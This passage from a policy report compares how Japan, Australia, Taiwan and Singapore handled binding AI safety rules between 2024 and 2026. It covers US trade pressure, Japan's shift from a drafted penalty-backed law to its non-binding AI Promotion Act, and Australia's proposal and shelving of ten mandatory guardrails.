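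The three governments could sign without defying Washington on safety, because the statement barely covers it. The statement praises the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but does not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. Its priorities include wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* explains that President Emmanuel Macron, the host, had wanted to emphasise innovation and investment. France was therefore partly responsible for the move away from safety, and other governments went along with it.

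The European Union was also becoming more cautious about regulation. That same week, the European Commission said it planned to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. European companies and some member states had asked for more time, so American pressure was not the only cause.

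The delay gave governments elsewhere a reason to hesitate over laws on high-risk uses, the kind Australia had proposed. It was a much weaker reason to reject a framework duty, because the Commission left in place the obligations for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal also came too late to influence Japan, whose parliament had passed the AI Promotion Act in May.

### What Washington asked for

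Trump's tariff threats over digital policy mainly targeted measures other than AI laws. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, he told officials to consider tariffs in response to digital services taxes, levies on the revenue of large online companies, and to foreign fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American firms. In August he threatened "substantial" additional tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or rules on digital services and markets. Such broad threats made any new digital law riskier, even one unrelated to taxes or social media.

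The trade agreements that followed are more specific. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for American technology companies, compares ten binding trade agreements that the Trump administration has concluded. Of the four governments, only Taiwan is party to one of them. CCIA sorts the digital terms by the barrier they address, such as platform regulation, restrictions on moving data, payments to news publishers and digital taxes, and has no category for AI safety.

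American negotiators named a kind of law they wanted to prevent. Cambodia, for example, promised not to introduce digital competition rules that "unreasonably or unjustifiably" restrict American commerce.

**Taiwan.** The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which stand in for embassies, signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* on 12 February 2026. Taiwan agreed not to impose digital services taxes, discriminate against American digital services or charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. It also agreed to let business data move across "trusted borders". In return, the United States would generally apply a 15% tariff to Taiwanese goods, according to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The United States may end the agreement and restore higher tariffs if Taiwan makes a digital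 trade deal with a "covered nation", a category in American law that includes China.

None of the agreement's five digital articles mentions AI, and a framework duty would probably comply with them because a threshold of 10^26 operations treats companies the same wherever they come from. American officials could object that such a duty would fall mostly on American companies in practice. The article on taxes covers discrimination "in law or in fact", but the article on digital services lacks that phrase, which weakens their objection.

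Taiwan cannot require American companies to give access to source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business, and a more intrusive law could violate that restriction. Regulators can still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection, but it is less clear whether Taiwan could require every developer to hand over confidential test results before releasing a model.

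The enforcement clause may matter more than the exact wording. If Washington thinks Taiwan has broken the agreement, it can act under US law after consulting Taiwan "when practicable". It also keeps the right to impose tariffs for other reasons, including national security. Taiwan's government therefore has a reason to avoid laws that might anger Washington, even if the agreement allows them.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his powers in imposing the "reciprocal" tariffs on which the Taiwan-US trade deal was based. Trump responded with a global tariff under a different law (Taipei Times, 2026). By April the deal had stalled (Chuang, *Supreme Court ruling stalls Taiwan-US trade deal, zero-tariff car imports in limbo*).

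Japan and the United States signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. They said they intended to promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", encourage exports of each other's AI products and make their guidelines work together. The American AI safety institute had already dropped "safety" from its name, and the two governments planned to refocus its partnership with its Japanese counterpart on promoting innovation "by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem".

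The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) describes the deals' aim as helping to "align regulatory and standards approaches". This is evidence that Washington wanted to influence how Japan governs AI. But the memorandum with Japan is not legally binding and contains no request that Japan repeal or reject any particular rule. Japan conceded little by signing, because its AI law already had no penalties.

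American complaints about Australian digital policy centred on a plan to charge large platforms that do not pay news publishers, and on local-content requirements for streaming services. Australia legislated the streaming requirements anyway in November 2025. Neither dispute was about testing AI models.

Singapore had little to concede to the United States because it has no digital services tax, and the two countries' free trade agreement has barred discrimination against American digital products since 2004. Trump still included Singapore in the 10% tariff he imposed on most countries in April 2025. The talks that followed were mainly about medicines and semiconductors.

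### Did American pressure stop binding AI rules?

The table compares each government's decision with the closest American action. The dates can rule out some versions of the claim that pressure worked, but they cannot prove it.

| Government | Decision on AI rules | Closest American action | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary framework, January 2019 | Tariffs, April 2025 | Decision came six years earlier |
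| Japan | Promotion act passed, May 2025 | Technology memorandum, October 2025 | Law came five months before the memorandum, but three months after Vance's speech |
| Taiwan | Basic act passed, December 2025 | Trade agreement, February 2026 | Law came before the agreement, but during the talks |
| Australia | National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails, December 2025 | Tariff threats, February and August 2025 | Decision came after the threats |

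American pressure in 2025 clearly did not cause Singapore to choose voluntary rules. At most, it gave the government another reason to keep them.

Although Taiwan signed its trade agreement with the United States after passing its basic act, Chuang reports that the talks lasted ten months, so they were under way while legislators were considering the act. Taiwanese officials had good reason to avoid a new dispute with the United States, which buys many of Taiwan's exports and supplies its weapons. But the government had published a draft basic act in July 2024, before Trump won the election. US pressure made the difference only if Taiwan was ready to add binding duties in 2025 and then decided against it. The trade agreement does not show whether that happened, though cabinet papers or negotiating records could.

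The timing fits Australia best, because its government proposed binding rules while Biden was president and abandoned them after a year of threats from Trump. Even so, the link is inferred from the sequence of events, and Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 is evidence against it. Australia began enforcing the ban, which carries large fines and applies mostly to American platforms, on 10 December 2025, about a week after publishing the AI plan. A government too afraid of Washington to regulate AI would be unlikely to confront Meta and Google in the same month. Fear of retaliation may still have mattered more for AI, because there was less public demand for regulation and the government wanted American investment in data centres.

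South Korea's case also weakens the claim. In its 2025 deal with Washington, the country made a non-binding promise that American companies would not face "unnecessary barriers" in digital regulation, according to CCIA. Its binding AI law still took effect in January 2026.

The later reversals are harder to explain if American pressure was decisive. Australia announced mandatory duties in November 2026 and Japan outlined penalties the same month, while Trump was still in office. The Supreme Court had taken away one of his tariff powers by then, but he had others. *Doubling Down* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, warned that tariffs under other laws might leave countries worse off than before. The two governments may have judged the threat less serious than in 2025, or the risks from AI more serious, but either way they were prepared to act despite American opposition.

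*Japan's AI Promotion Act* (Dogan Kosterit, 2025) links Japan's change in policy to events abroad. According to Kosterit, the government favoured strong regulation in early 2024, in line with Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, then moved to a light-touch approach as major countries came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. This is one observer's interpretation, and it describes Japan following a trend rather than giving in to a threat. Japan could have changed course because it feared falling behind, without any American official asking it to.

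The timing supports that reading. In December 2024, a month before Trump took office, a draft report by a Japanese government panel recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The panel's members knew Trump had won and had promised to scrap Biden's order, so they may have anticipated the new American policy. But Vance had not yet spoken in Paris, and the tariff threats over digital rules had not begun.

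## Japan sets aside binding rules and passes a promotion act, 2024 to 2025

In February 2024, four lawyers and a professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a law that would have placed safety and reporting duties on developers of large models, backed by fines and criminal penalties. The Japanese panel moved away from that plan in December 2024, when it recommended voluntary measures. The law that parliament passed in May 2025 contains no such duties and no penalties.

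### The draft of February 2024

The LDP set up an AI project team in January 2023 under Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house. By early 2024 the team wanted a law on generative AI within the year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*. The team received a draft "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) explains that this was a private proposal from members of the team's working group rather than a government bill.

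In their slides for the project team, the drafters argued that guidelines were not enough. The European Union, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for the most advanced models, and Japan could suffer in two ways if it did not. A company from a country outside the Hiroshima Process might offer a service in Japan without the government knowing anything about the model's training data or security. Or an American or European model might cause trouble in Japan, and its developer would answer first to the authorities with legal power over it, so Japan would get less information, and get it later, while the damage could spread.

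Under the draft, the government would designate developers whose models exceeded a certain size and served certain purposes. Each designated developer would have to:

- test models in especially high-risk areas, using both its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
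- have outsiders look for flaws and report them
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what its models can and cannot do
- support research on the risks AI poses to society

The drafters took these duties from the voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House in 2023, leaving out only a promise to build AI to address society's greatest problems. The law would state each duty in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, such as how often to test a model. Japan already used this arrangement, known as co-regulation, in its law on large online platforms.

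Developers would report regularly on their compliance to the government or a third party such as Japan's new AI Safety Institute. The government would review the reports, publish its findings and demand corrections where necessary. If a developer neglected its duties or had an incident, officials could require further reports and inspect its premises. A developer that broke the reporting duty or disobeyed an order could face a fine or criminal punishment.

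This was close to a framework duty. Developers would have had to test their models and account for their safety measures, but not to decide in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The proposal was still an outline when Japan gave it up, and it left open whether the public would see the companies' reports, how large the fines would be and where to set the size threshold.

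The outline still had influence. In April, the software industry lobby group BSA (2024) sent the project team recommendations on it. By May, part of the government was thinking along the same lines as the party's drafters. The Cabinet Office's AI strategy team recommended new rules for large foundation models that month, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka's paper for the Washington think tank CSIS.

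### The study group takes over

In July 2024 the government set up a study group to decide whether Japan needed an AI law. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group. The 14 members included employees of Fujitsu, NEC and the telecoms company NTT, along with lawyers, academics and a consumer adviser.

Two of the five people who wrote the party's draft, Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, also belonged to the group, and a third, Atsushi Okada, sat on the council above it. All three were therefore involved when the government reached a different answer, but the membership lists in the Cabinet Office's final report do not show what they argued.

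The group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies in August and September. Google, Meta and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary gave evidence, as did Japanese firms such as Preferred Networks, which develops its own AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of witnesses. The group held its last hearing on 12 September and next met on 26 December, when it had a draft report ready. Between those meetings, the LDP lost its majority in the lower house and Donald Trump won the American presidential election.

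On 26 December the group called for a law that would let the government gain developers' cooperation after a serious AI problem (The Japan Times, 2024). Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told officials to bring a bill to parliament promptly. A Cabinet Office briefing dated January 2025 already went through the bill article by article for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The public had a month from late December to comment on the draft report, and the group did not finish the final version until 4 February. Comments could still improve the wording, but were unlikely to change the kind of law Japan would get.

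### The case for voluntary effort

The study group's main principle was that the government should regulate by law only where it could not expect companies to deal with a risk voluntarily. It accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but argued that they could also hold back the regulated field and that officials would need time to define exactly what was prohibited. Guidelines could be changed faster, but they depended on companies' goodwill.

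In the government's provisional translation, the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group's draft *Interim Report (Tentative)* also warned that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules might make them "hesitate unnecessarily" over research and new services. If so, a vague rule could do more damage in Japan than elsewhere. Companies that obey every rule may also follow good guidelines without the threat of a fine.

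The group did not explain why overseas developers would share the cautious habits it attributed to Japanese companies, though it acknowledged that overseas companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. It wanted any new system to cover them, partly because rules for domestic firms alone would put those firms at a disadvantage. Officials could approach a foreign company through its branch or representative in Japan, if it had one.

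Its other main argument was that Japan already had laws against much of the harm AI could do. The report describes cases in which people used AI to put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, to write a computer virus, and to invent a woman's persona to trick victims out of money. Existing criminal law covered all three. A table in the final report lists 14 kinds of risk and the laws that apply to each, from copyright and privacy to malfunctioning self-driving cars.

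Thirteen of the 14 rows list at least one law, though some of the matches are weak. For a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and dies by suicide, the table lists only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which mainly sets policy for governments. The group wrote "none" under applicable laws in the last row, which covers artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things as well as a person) escaping human control.

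The table has no row for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The group discussed these weapons elsewhere and left them, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks, for security ministries to consider further. Its survey of existing law was therefore weakest on loss of control and weapons, the dangers that safety frameworks are meant to address. Even where an existing law applied, it usually required nothing of the model's developer before release.

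The group also doubted that lawmakers could identify dangerous models by how much computation was used to train them, because smaller models were becoming very capable. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheap and powerful model. CSIS notes that this barely affected the final report, because the group had already rejected rules aimed only at large models. The group's doubt was reasonable, but it is a reason to choose a better threshold or update it regularly. The European Union and California have both kept a computing threshold despite the same problem.

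### What the figures can support

In its outline of the bill, the Cabinet Office justified the law with figures showing that Japan was slow to adopt AI and that the Japanese public distrusted it. The first two rows of the table come from a 2024 government white paper and the last two from a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG.

| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
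| Individuals who use generative AI | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

Private investment in AI was also low. Japan ranked twelfth in the world in 2023 with about $700 million, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States and $3.8 billion in Britain.

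These figures are a good reason to act on AI, but they do not favour promotion over regulation. Of the 17 countries KPMG surveyed, Japan had the lowest share of people who felt protected by current rules. In another survey cited by the study group, 22% of people reluctant to use generative AI said proper monitoring and auditing would change their minds, one of the most common answers. A government could conclude from these results that binding rules would help people trust AI and therefore use it more.

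The usage figures also mostly cover customers, whereas the duties in the 2024 draft would have applied to a handful of developers. Those duties could have slowed adoption if foreign developers had delayed releasing their models in Japan, but the study group did not estimate how likely that was.

### What the Act requires of companies

The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025), and parliament passed it on 28 May. Most of it took effect on 4 June. The remaining parts, on a national AI plan and a headquarters to run AI policy, followed on 1 September. The Act has 28 articles in four chapters, but in substance only Article 7 is addressed to companies, according to a One Asia Lawyers Group newsletter on Japan's AI laws (2026).

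Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI must make reasonable efforts to use it to become more efficient, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. The government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, says businesses "shall cooperate", which is firmer than the "endeavor to cooperate" in the Future of Privacy Forum's account. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* also applies "reasonable efforts" only to the duty to use AI. The difference is small in practice because the Act does not punish companies that refuse to cooperate.

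Article 13 directs the government to write guidelines that match international norms. Companies have no separate duty to follow the guidelines, although officials can cite the duty to cooperate.

Under **Article 16**, the government collects information on AI development and use in Japan and abroad and analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. It can use the findings to give companies guidance and advice. This is the Act's closest provision to the study group's proposal for investigating serious incidents, but officials have no power to enter buildings or demand documents.

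Article 25(2) lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, ask anyone for cooperation when it considers this especially necessary. A company can lawfully decline any such request, as it can one from a junior official, but a request from the prime minister carries more weight.

Whether the government can name companies under the Act is less certain than summaries suggest. The official English outline lists "guidance, advice and announcement" among the government's tasks, but the Japanese version says only that the government provides information. The Future of Privacy Forum's account relies on Japanese news reports that the government would probably be able to name companies in serious cases. Clifford Chance also described a potential "name and shame" approach, but warned that the bill's abstract language left the extent of the government's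 authority unclear.

The distance between the 2024 draft and the Act is easiest to see side by side.

| | Draft of February 2024 | Act of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of large models | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Safety measures | Seven duties, with details set by industry | None in the Act; voluntary guidelines |
| Reporting | Regular compliance reports | None; government may ask for cooperation |
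| Investigation | Compulsory reports and on-site inspections | Research and analysis that depend on cooperation |
| Publicity | Government publishes its reviews | Government informs the public and may name companies |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |

The Act leaves room for stricter rules. Article 10 requires the government to take whatever legislative and financial measures its AI policy needs, and a supplementary provision calls for a review of the law.

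### The guidelines and the Basic Plan

The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. The guidelines recommend that everyone involved with AI match precautions to the level of risk, involve the people affected, manage risks from development to use, and adapt quickly as the technology changes. They explicitly include overseas businesses, according to White & Case.

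In a draft outline of the guidelines, Japan's Cabinet Office asked research bodies and businesses to set up internal oversight of AI, be transparent and ensure "sufficient" safety, but it gave no test for what counts as sufficient. It also envisaged the AI Safety Institute carrying out technical evaluations of AI models. These could give the government its own evidence about a model, especially one that anyone can download. If a developer keeps its model private, the institute would depend on that developer for deeper access.

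Four days later the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, which sets out how the government will promote AI. The government must revise the plan at least once a year. The plan's four aims are to use AI more, build it in Japan, make it trustworthy and adapt society to it. In an earlier outline, the Cabinet Office said it was time for a "counteroffensive" after years of falling behind.

The government's draft budget for fiscal year 2026 allotted 502.7 billion yen to AI. Of that, 455.9 billion was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI, including 387.3 billion for a foundation model meant for robots and other machines. AI governance got 1.1 billion yen, about 0.2% of the total. Writing rules costs far less than building models, so the share understates the priority officials give to safety. But 1.1 billion yen leaves little money for testing advanced models or investigating incidents.

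The Cabinet Office took a slightly stronger voluntary approach to copyright. Its draft code of 26 December 2025 asks generative AI companies to declare on their websites that they accept its principles, such as disclosing the types of data used in training, and to explain why if they do not apply one. The code has no fines either, but outsiders can see which companies have not responded. The government could have asked for safety frameworks in the same way, without penalties.

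### Which reasons explain the change

The government's stated reasons were low AI use and investment, public anxiety, and the wish to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. The budget shows it meant them. But most of these reasons already applied in February 2024, when people close to the ruling party were drafting penalties, so they alone cannot explain why the government changed course.

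Taira's career illustrates this. He led the party team that received the draft, and he was digital minister by the study group's final meeting. Cabinet Office minutes record him telling the council that Japan had always aimed to be the world's most "AI-friendly" country by keeping risks low and benefits high, and that this stance would not waver. Being AI-friendly can mean having no penalties or having a few clear rules that make customers less nervous, and he evidently saw no conflict between the aim and the draft his team had considered.

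Japan's tradition of administrative guidance explains the form of the law better than its timing. In administrative guidance, officials ask a company to change what it is doing without issuing a binding order. This has often worked in Japan because companies expect to deal with the same ministry for years and want its goodwill. Once ministers dropped the idea of penalties, a law built on requests and advice was familiar to everyone who would have to use it. Japan also had a long-standing habit of relying on existing law, and the study group strengthened the case for doing so by working through the statutes risk by risk.

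The politics did change during 2024. In a paper for CSIS, Habuka points to the retreat from regulation in the United States, second thoughts in Europe and the LDP's loss of its majority in October, which made ambitious bills harder to pass. The gap in the study group's meetings fits his account, since the group heard its witnesses before the two elections and produced its draft after them. The companies it heard in September may also have persuaded the group. Habuka also mentions a technical reason, which is that nobody could yet reliably assess the safety of advanced models.

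The government's loss of its majority plausibly explains why it chose a bill that would pass easily, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving out every duty on developers. With 77% of the public in favour of regulation, some opposition members might well have supported modest reporting rules, and there is no sign that the government tried to find out. Most likely, the government's aims stayed the same, but pursuing them with binding rules became politically harder at home and abroad.

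### If a foreign developer said no

Suppose criminals used an American or Chinese company's model to attack Japanese hospitals, and the company refused to share its internal test results. Under the Act, the government could ask again, through the prime minister if necessary. It could also advise the company to change the model, and it could tell the public what it knew, perhaps including the company's name. If the company had broken another law, such as the privacy law, the responsible regulator could enforce that law. Ministries could also stop buying the product. But the government could not use the Act to fine the company, search its offices or order it to withdraw the model.

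Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company worse for not following administrative guidance. Officials do apply informal pressure, but it works best on companies that need something from a ministry, and a developer that serves Japan over the internet from California may need very little.

Defenders of the Act expect companies to comply largely to protect their reputations. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that public naming could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese businesses value their reputations so highly. The study group said that writing a duty into law can influence companies at home and abroad even without a penalty. This is plausible for Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, which sell to large Japanese companies whose managers would not want to explain why their supplier had defied the cabinet. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to read the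 lack of penalties as permission to do nothing, because the guidelines shape what is expected of them in practice.

Critics reply that reputation works only if the public learns something damaging, and here the government would still be trying to obtain that information. It could announce that a company had refused to answer, but the company could cite trade secrets, and most customers couldn't judge whether that was justified. Before the bill passed, Habuka also pointed out that companies that cooperate may be criticized for what they disclose, while those that refuse escape scrutiny. He proposed that officials use the information mainly to collect good practice and limit who sees sensitive material. That would make cooperation safer for willing companies but would do little about a company determined to keep quiet.

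The government encountered this difficulty early with DeepSeek. On 6 February 2025 officials warned ministries that the company stored data on servers in China, where Chinese law applied. Private companies remained free to use the model, and many Japanese technology firms were already adapting it, since anyone could download its weights. Neither embarrassing DeepSeek in public nor fining it would have removed the downloaded copies.

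When asked about DeepSeek in parliament, Ishiba said the planned law would let the government issue guidance first and take stronger measures if guidance failed. The Act that passed three months later provides for guidance but, apart from possible publicity, no stronger measure, so the government would have to return to parliament to get one. Officials kept that option open in the second Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, by promising an "active and constant review" of Japan's AI rules, including the Act.

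## Australia proposes ten mandatory guardrails and shelves them, 2023 to 2025

In September 2024, the Australian government concluded that voluntary rules were not enough. It proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that build or use high-risk AI, and planned to apply them to every general-purpose model. In December 2025, it chose to rely on existing law, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute instead.

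### Why the government wanted binding rules

The government began consulting on AI regulation in June 2023 and published its first conclusions in January 2024, in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The government recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier models and noted that Australian applications can contain models built overseas.

A temporary expert group then led work on a proposal, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). Its members included the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, opened public consultation on the proposal in September 2024, according to Abbott's *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024).

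In its 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources called Australia's regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It argued that many existing laws put duties on businesses that use AI, not on the companies that develop it. These laws also tend to apply after someone has been harmed, when the victim may be unable to find out how the AI system reached its decision.

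The department also had evidence that companies overrate their own compliance. In a 2024 survey of Australian organisations, 78% believed their AI systems were in line with the government's voluntary ethics principles, but only 29% had adopted the practices this requires, according to Allens' *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024). More guidance alone would probably not close that gap, because a company that wrongly believes it complies has no reason to change.

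The government argued that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that binding guardrails would raise that trust, so it did not present them as a sacrifice of growth for safety.

### The ten guardrails

An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that covers staff responsibilities, training and its policies for managing data and risk
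2. find and reduce risks throughout the system's life
3. secure the system, check the quality of its data and disclose where the data came from
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI is making decisions about them, when they are talking to AI, and when AI has produced content
7. give people a way to challenge a decision or complain
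8. share information with other companies that build or use the system
9. keep records that the authorities can inspect
10. complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it has met the other guardrails, before release and periodically afterwards

Developers and deployers would share these duties according to what each could control. If a hospital bought a diagnostic tool, the tool's developer would test the underlying model and explain its limits, while the hospital would supervise its use and report failures to the developer. A deployer that altered a model heavily might itself count as a developer, and the department asked for advice on how much alteration that should require.

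On the same day, the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* describes as closely aligned with the mandatory version. The main difference was in the last item, where the voluntary standard asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect and the mandatory proposal required a conformity assessment. Companies could use the standard to prepare for the law they expected.

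### What counted as high risk

The government proposed defining high-risk AI by principles instead of a fixed list of uses. An organisation would consider whether its system could harm people's human rights, health, safety or legal position. It would also consider harm to groups, including cultural groups, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be.

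Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups. A program that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Facial recognition is low-risk when used to unlock a phone, but may not be when used to decide who can receive a government service.

Principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but they leave companies less certain about what the law requires. The department therefore asked whether a list like the European Union's would work better.

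The government proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models without this assessment, because nobody can foresee every use of such a model and a regulator that waited for clear harm might act too late. It also asked whether a narrower test, such as a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, would be better.

The proposed definition of a general-purpose model was so broad that it included many small models with no dangerous abilities. The Reserve Bank of Australia asked for clarity on the concept in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. Because "developer" also included anyone who adapted a model, a start-up that modified a free one could have faced some of the same duties as OpenAI.

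### How close the proposal came to a framework duty

The guardrails contained most of the parts of a framework duty but did not combine them into a single duty. Comparing them with the law California passed a year later shows what was missing.

| | Australian proposal, September 2024 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI; all general-purpose models | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those above $500 million in revenue |
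| Published document | Accountability process, including risk policies | Full safety framework |
| Dangerous capabilities | Developers test for them, but need not set thresholds in advance | Developers set thresholds and plan their response |
| Notice of training | Developers tell the government about training runs for potentially dangerous models | None |
| Incident reports | From deployers to developers | From developers to the state, within 15 days or 24 hours |
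| Check before release | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Developer publishes a summary of its own risk assessments |
| Penalty | Undecided | Up to $1 million per violation |

The fourth guardrail would have required developers of general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The ninth would have required companies training large, advanced models with potentially dangerous abilities to disclose the training runs to the Australian government. The department took this idea from Joe Biden's executive order. Disclosure would have given officials earlier warning than California's law does.

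The largest omission in the proposed guardrails was a requirement that developers name in advance the capability that would make them stop. Developers would have had to manage their risks, and the department mentioned that some risks might be severe enough for a developer to reconsider deployment. But without a stated threshold, outsiders would have struggled to show that a company had broken its own rules. The government would also have had no right to receive incident reports promptly, although it could have asked for records.

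### Three ways to legislate

The department set out three ways to give the guardrails legal force and did not choose between them.

The first option was to add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time, so that the medicines regulator would apply them to medical software and the financial regulators to banks. Companies would deal with officials they already knew, and the government could learn as it went. But each regulator might interpret the guardrails differently or decide it had more urgent work.

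Under the second option, parliament would pass a framework law with common definitions and requirements. These would take effect only when other laws referred to them. Terms would be more consistent, but enforcement would still depend on the powers of existing regulators.

The third option was an Australian AI Act, enforced by an independent regulator that could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. To avoid duplication, the Act would not apply where a sector's own law already offered equal protection.

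The choice affected how far the government could regulate frontier developers. The department warned that the first option could impose checks before release only in sectors whose laws already allowed them, and that the second might not reach developers at all because existing laws lacked the scope. Only an AI Act would have created a general power over the companies that train models. Under the first option, a government could have adopted all ten guardrails and still had no authority over a model's training.

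### Consultation and a new minister

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, after four weeks. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. The total later passed 300.

Lawyers who responded largely accepted the government's view of the problem. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the government's paper thoughtfully prepared and noted its premise that current law might not adequately remedy some harms. The academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* that the laws and the systems for enforcing them were not fit for purpose.

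A Senate committee on AI also recommended legislation, chiefly a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses, iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Businesses, however, emphasised the danger to productivity and innovation, according to Dogan Kosterit's *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (2026).

The department had drawn on the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill for its proposal, partly so that companies could follow similar rules in several countries. But Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was prorogued.

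The governing Labor Party won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his cabinet post in a contest between party factions. Tim Ayres replaced him as industry minister, and Andrew Charlton became assistant minister for technology. Husic kept arguing for a standalone AI law, which the government later rejected, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

His removal took the proposal's main advocate out of cabinet. But Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported that three months after the election, the government was still preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated Act. Something else must have helped change the government's position between August and December.

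### The Productivity Commission asks for a pause

The Productivity Commission is an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy. In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it to find reforms that would raise the country's slow productivity growth. Its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), recommended in August 2025 that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails.

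The Commission wanted regulators to first ask whether each use of AI made serious harm more likely, and whether existing law could deal with the extra risk if they explained or enforced it better. If existing law still fell short, the government should amend it or write a rule that applied to any technology. A law specifically about AI would be a last resort.

It objected in particular to applying the guardrails to every high-risk use, even where other rules might work better, and to treating capable general-purpose models as high-risk by default. It warned that a new law written before these reviews were complete could duplicate existing rules at considerable cost and for little benefit.

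This is a sensible way to regulate medical software or credit scoring. The medicines regulator had already reviewed its own rules and found them robust, though some definitions needed updating. The approach works less well for a frontier model, whose developer makes important safety decisions before anyone has chosen a use for it. The Commission listed four public reviews, which covered health care, medical products, consumer law and copyright. None covered the training of advanced models, and no Australian regulator was responsible for it.

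The Commission also observed that few of AI's risks are entirely new. Deepfakes and fraud existed before AI made them cheaper, so the law should address the risk AI adds. The same applies to biological weapons, but the risk AI adds there may depend almost entirely on what a developer finds in testing and does about it.

The Commission based its case partly on evidence from businesses. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby group, told it that uncertainty over the new rules was discouraging investment. The accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the timetable, how high risk would be defined and who would be legally responsible. Montu, a health care company, feared overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

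These companies complained partly that they did not know what the law would be. A pause would prolong the uncertainty that a clear statute would end, though perhaps with rules they disliked. The Commission accepted that it was hard to tell whether such concerns had reduced investment, because there was little evidence comparing Australia with similar countries.

### What the A$116 billion estimate measures

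News coverage of the interim report often led with the Commission's estimate that AI could add A$116 billion to Australia's economy.

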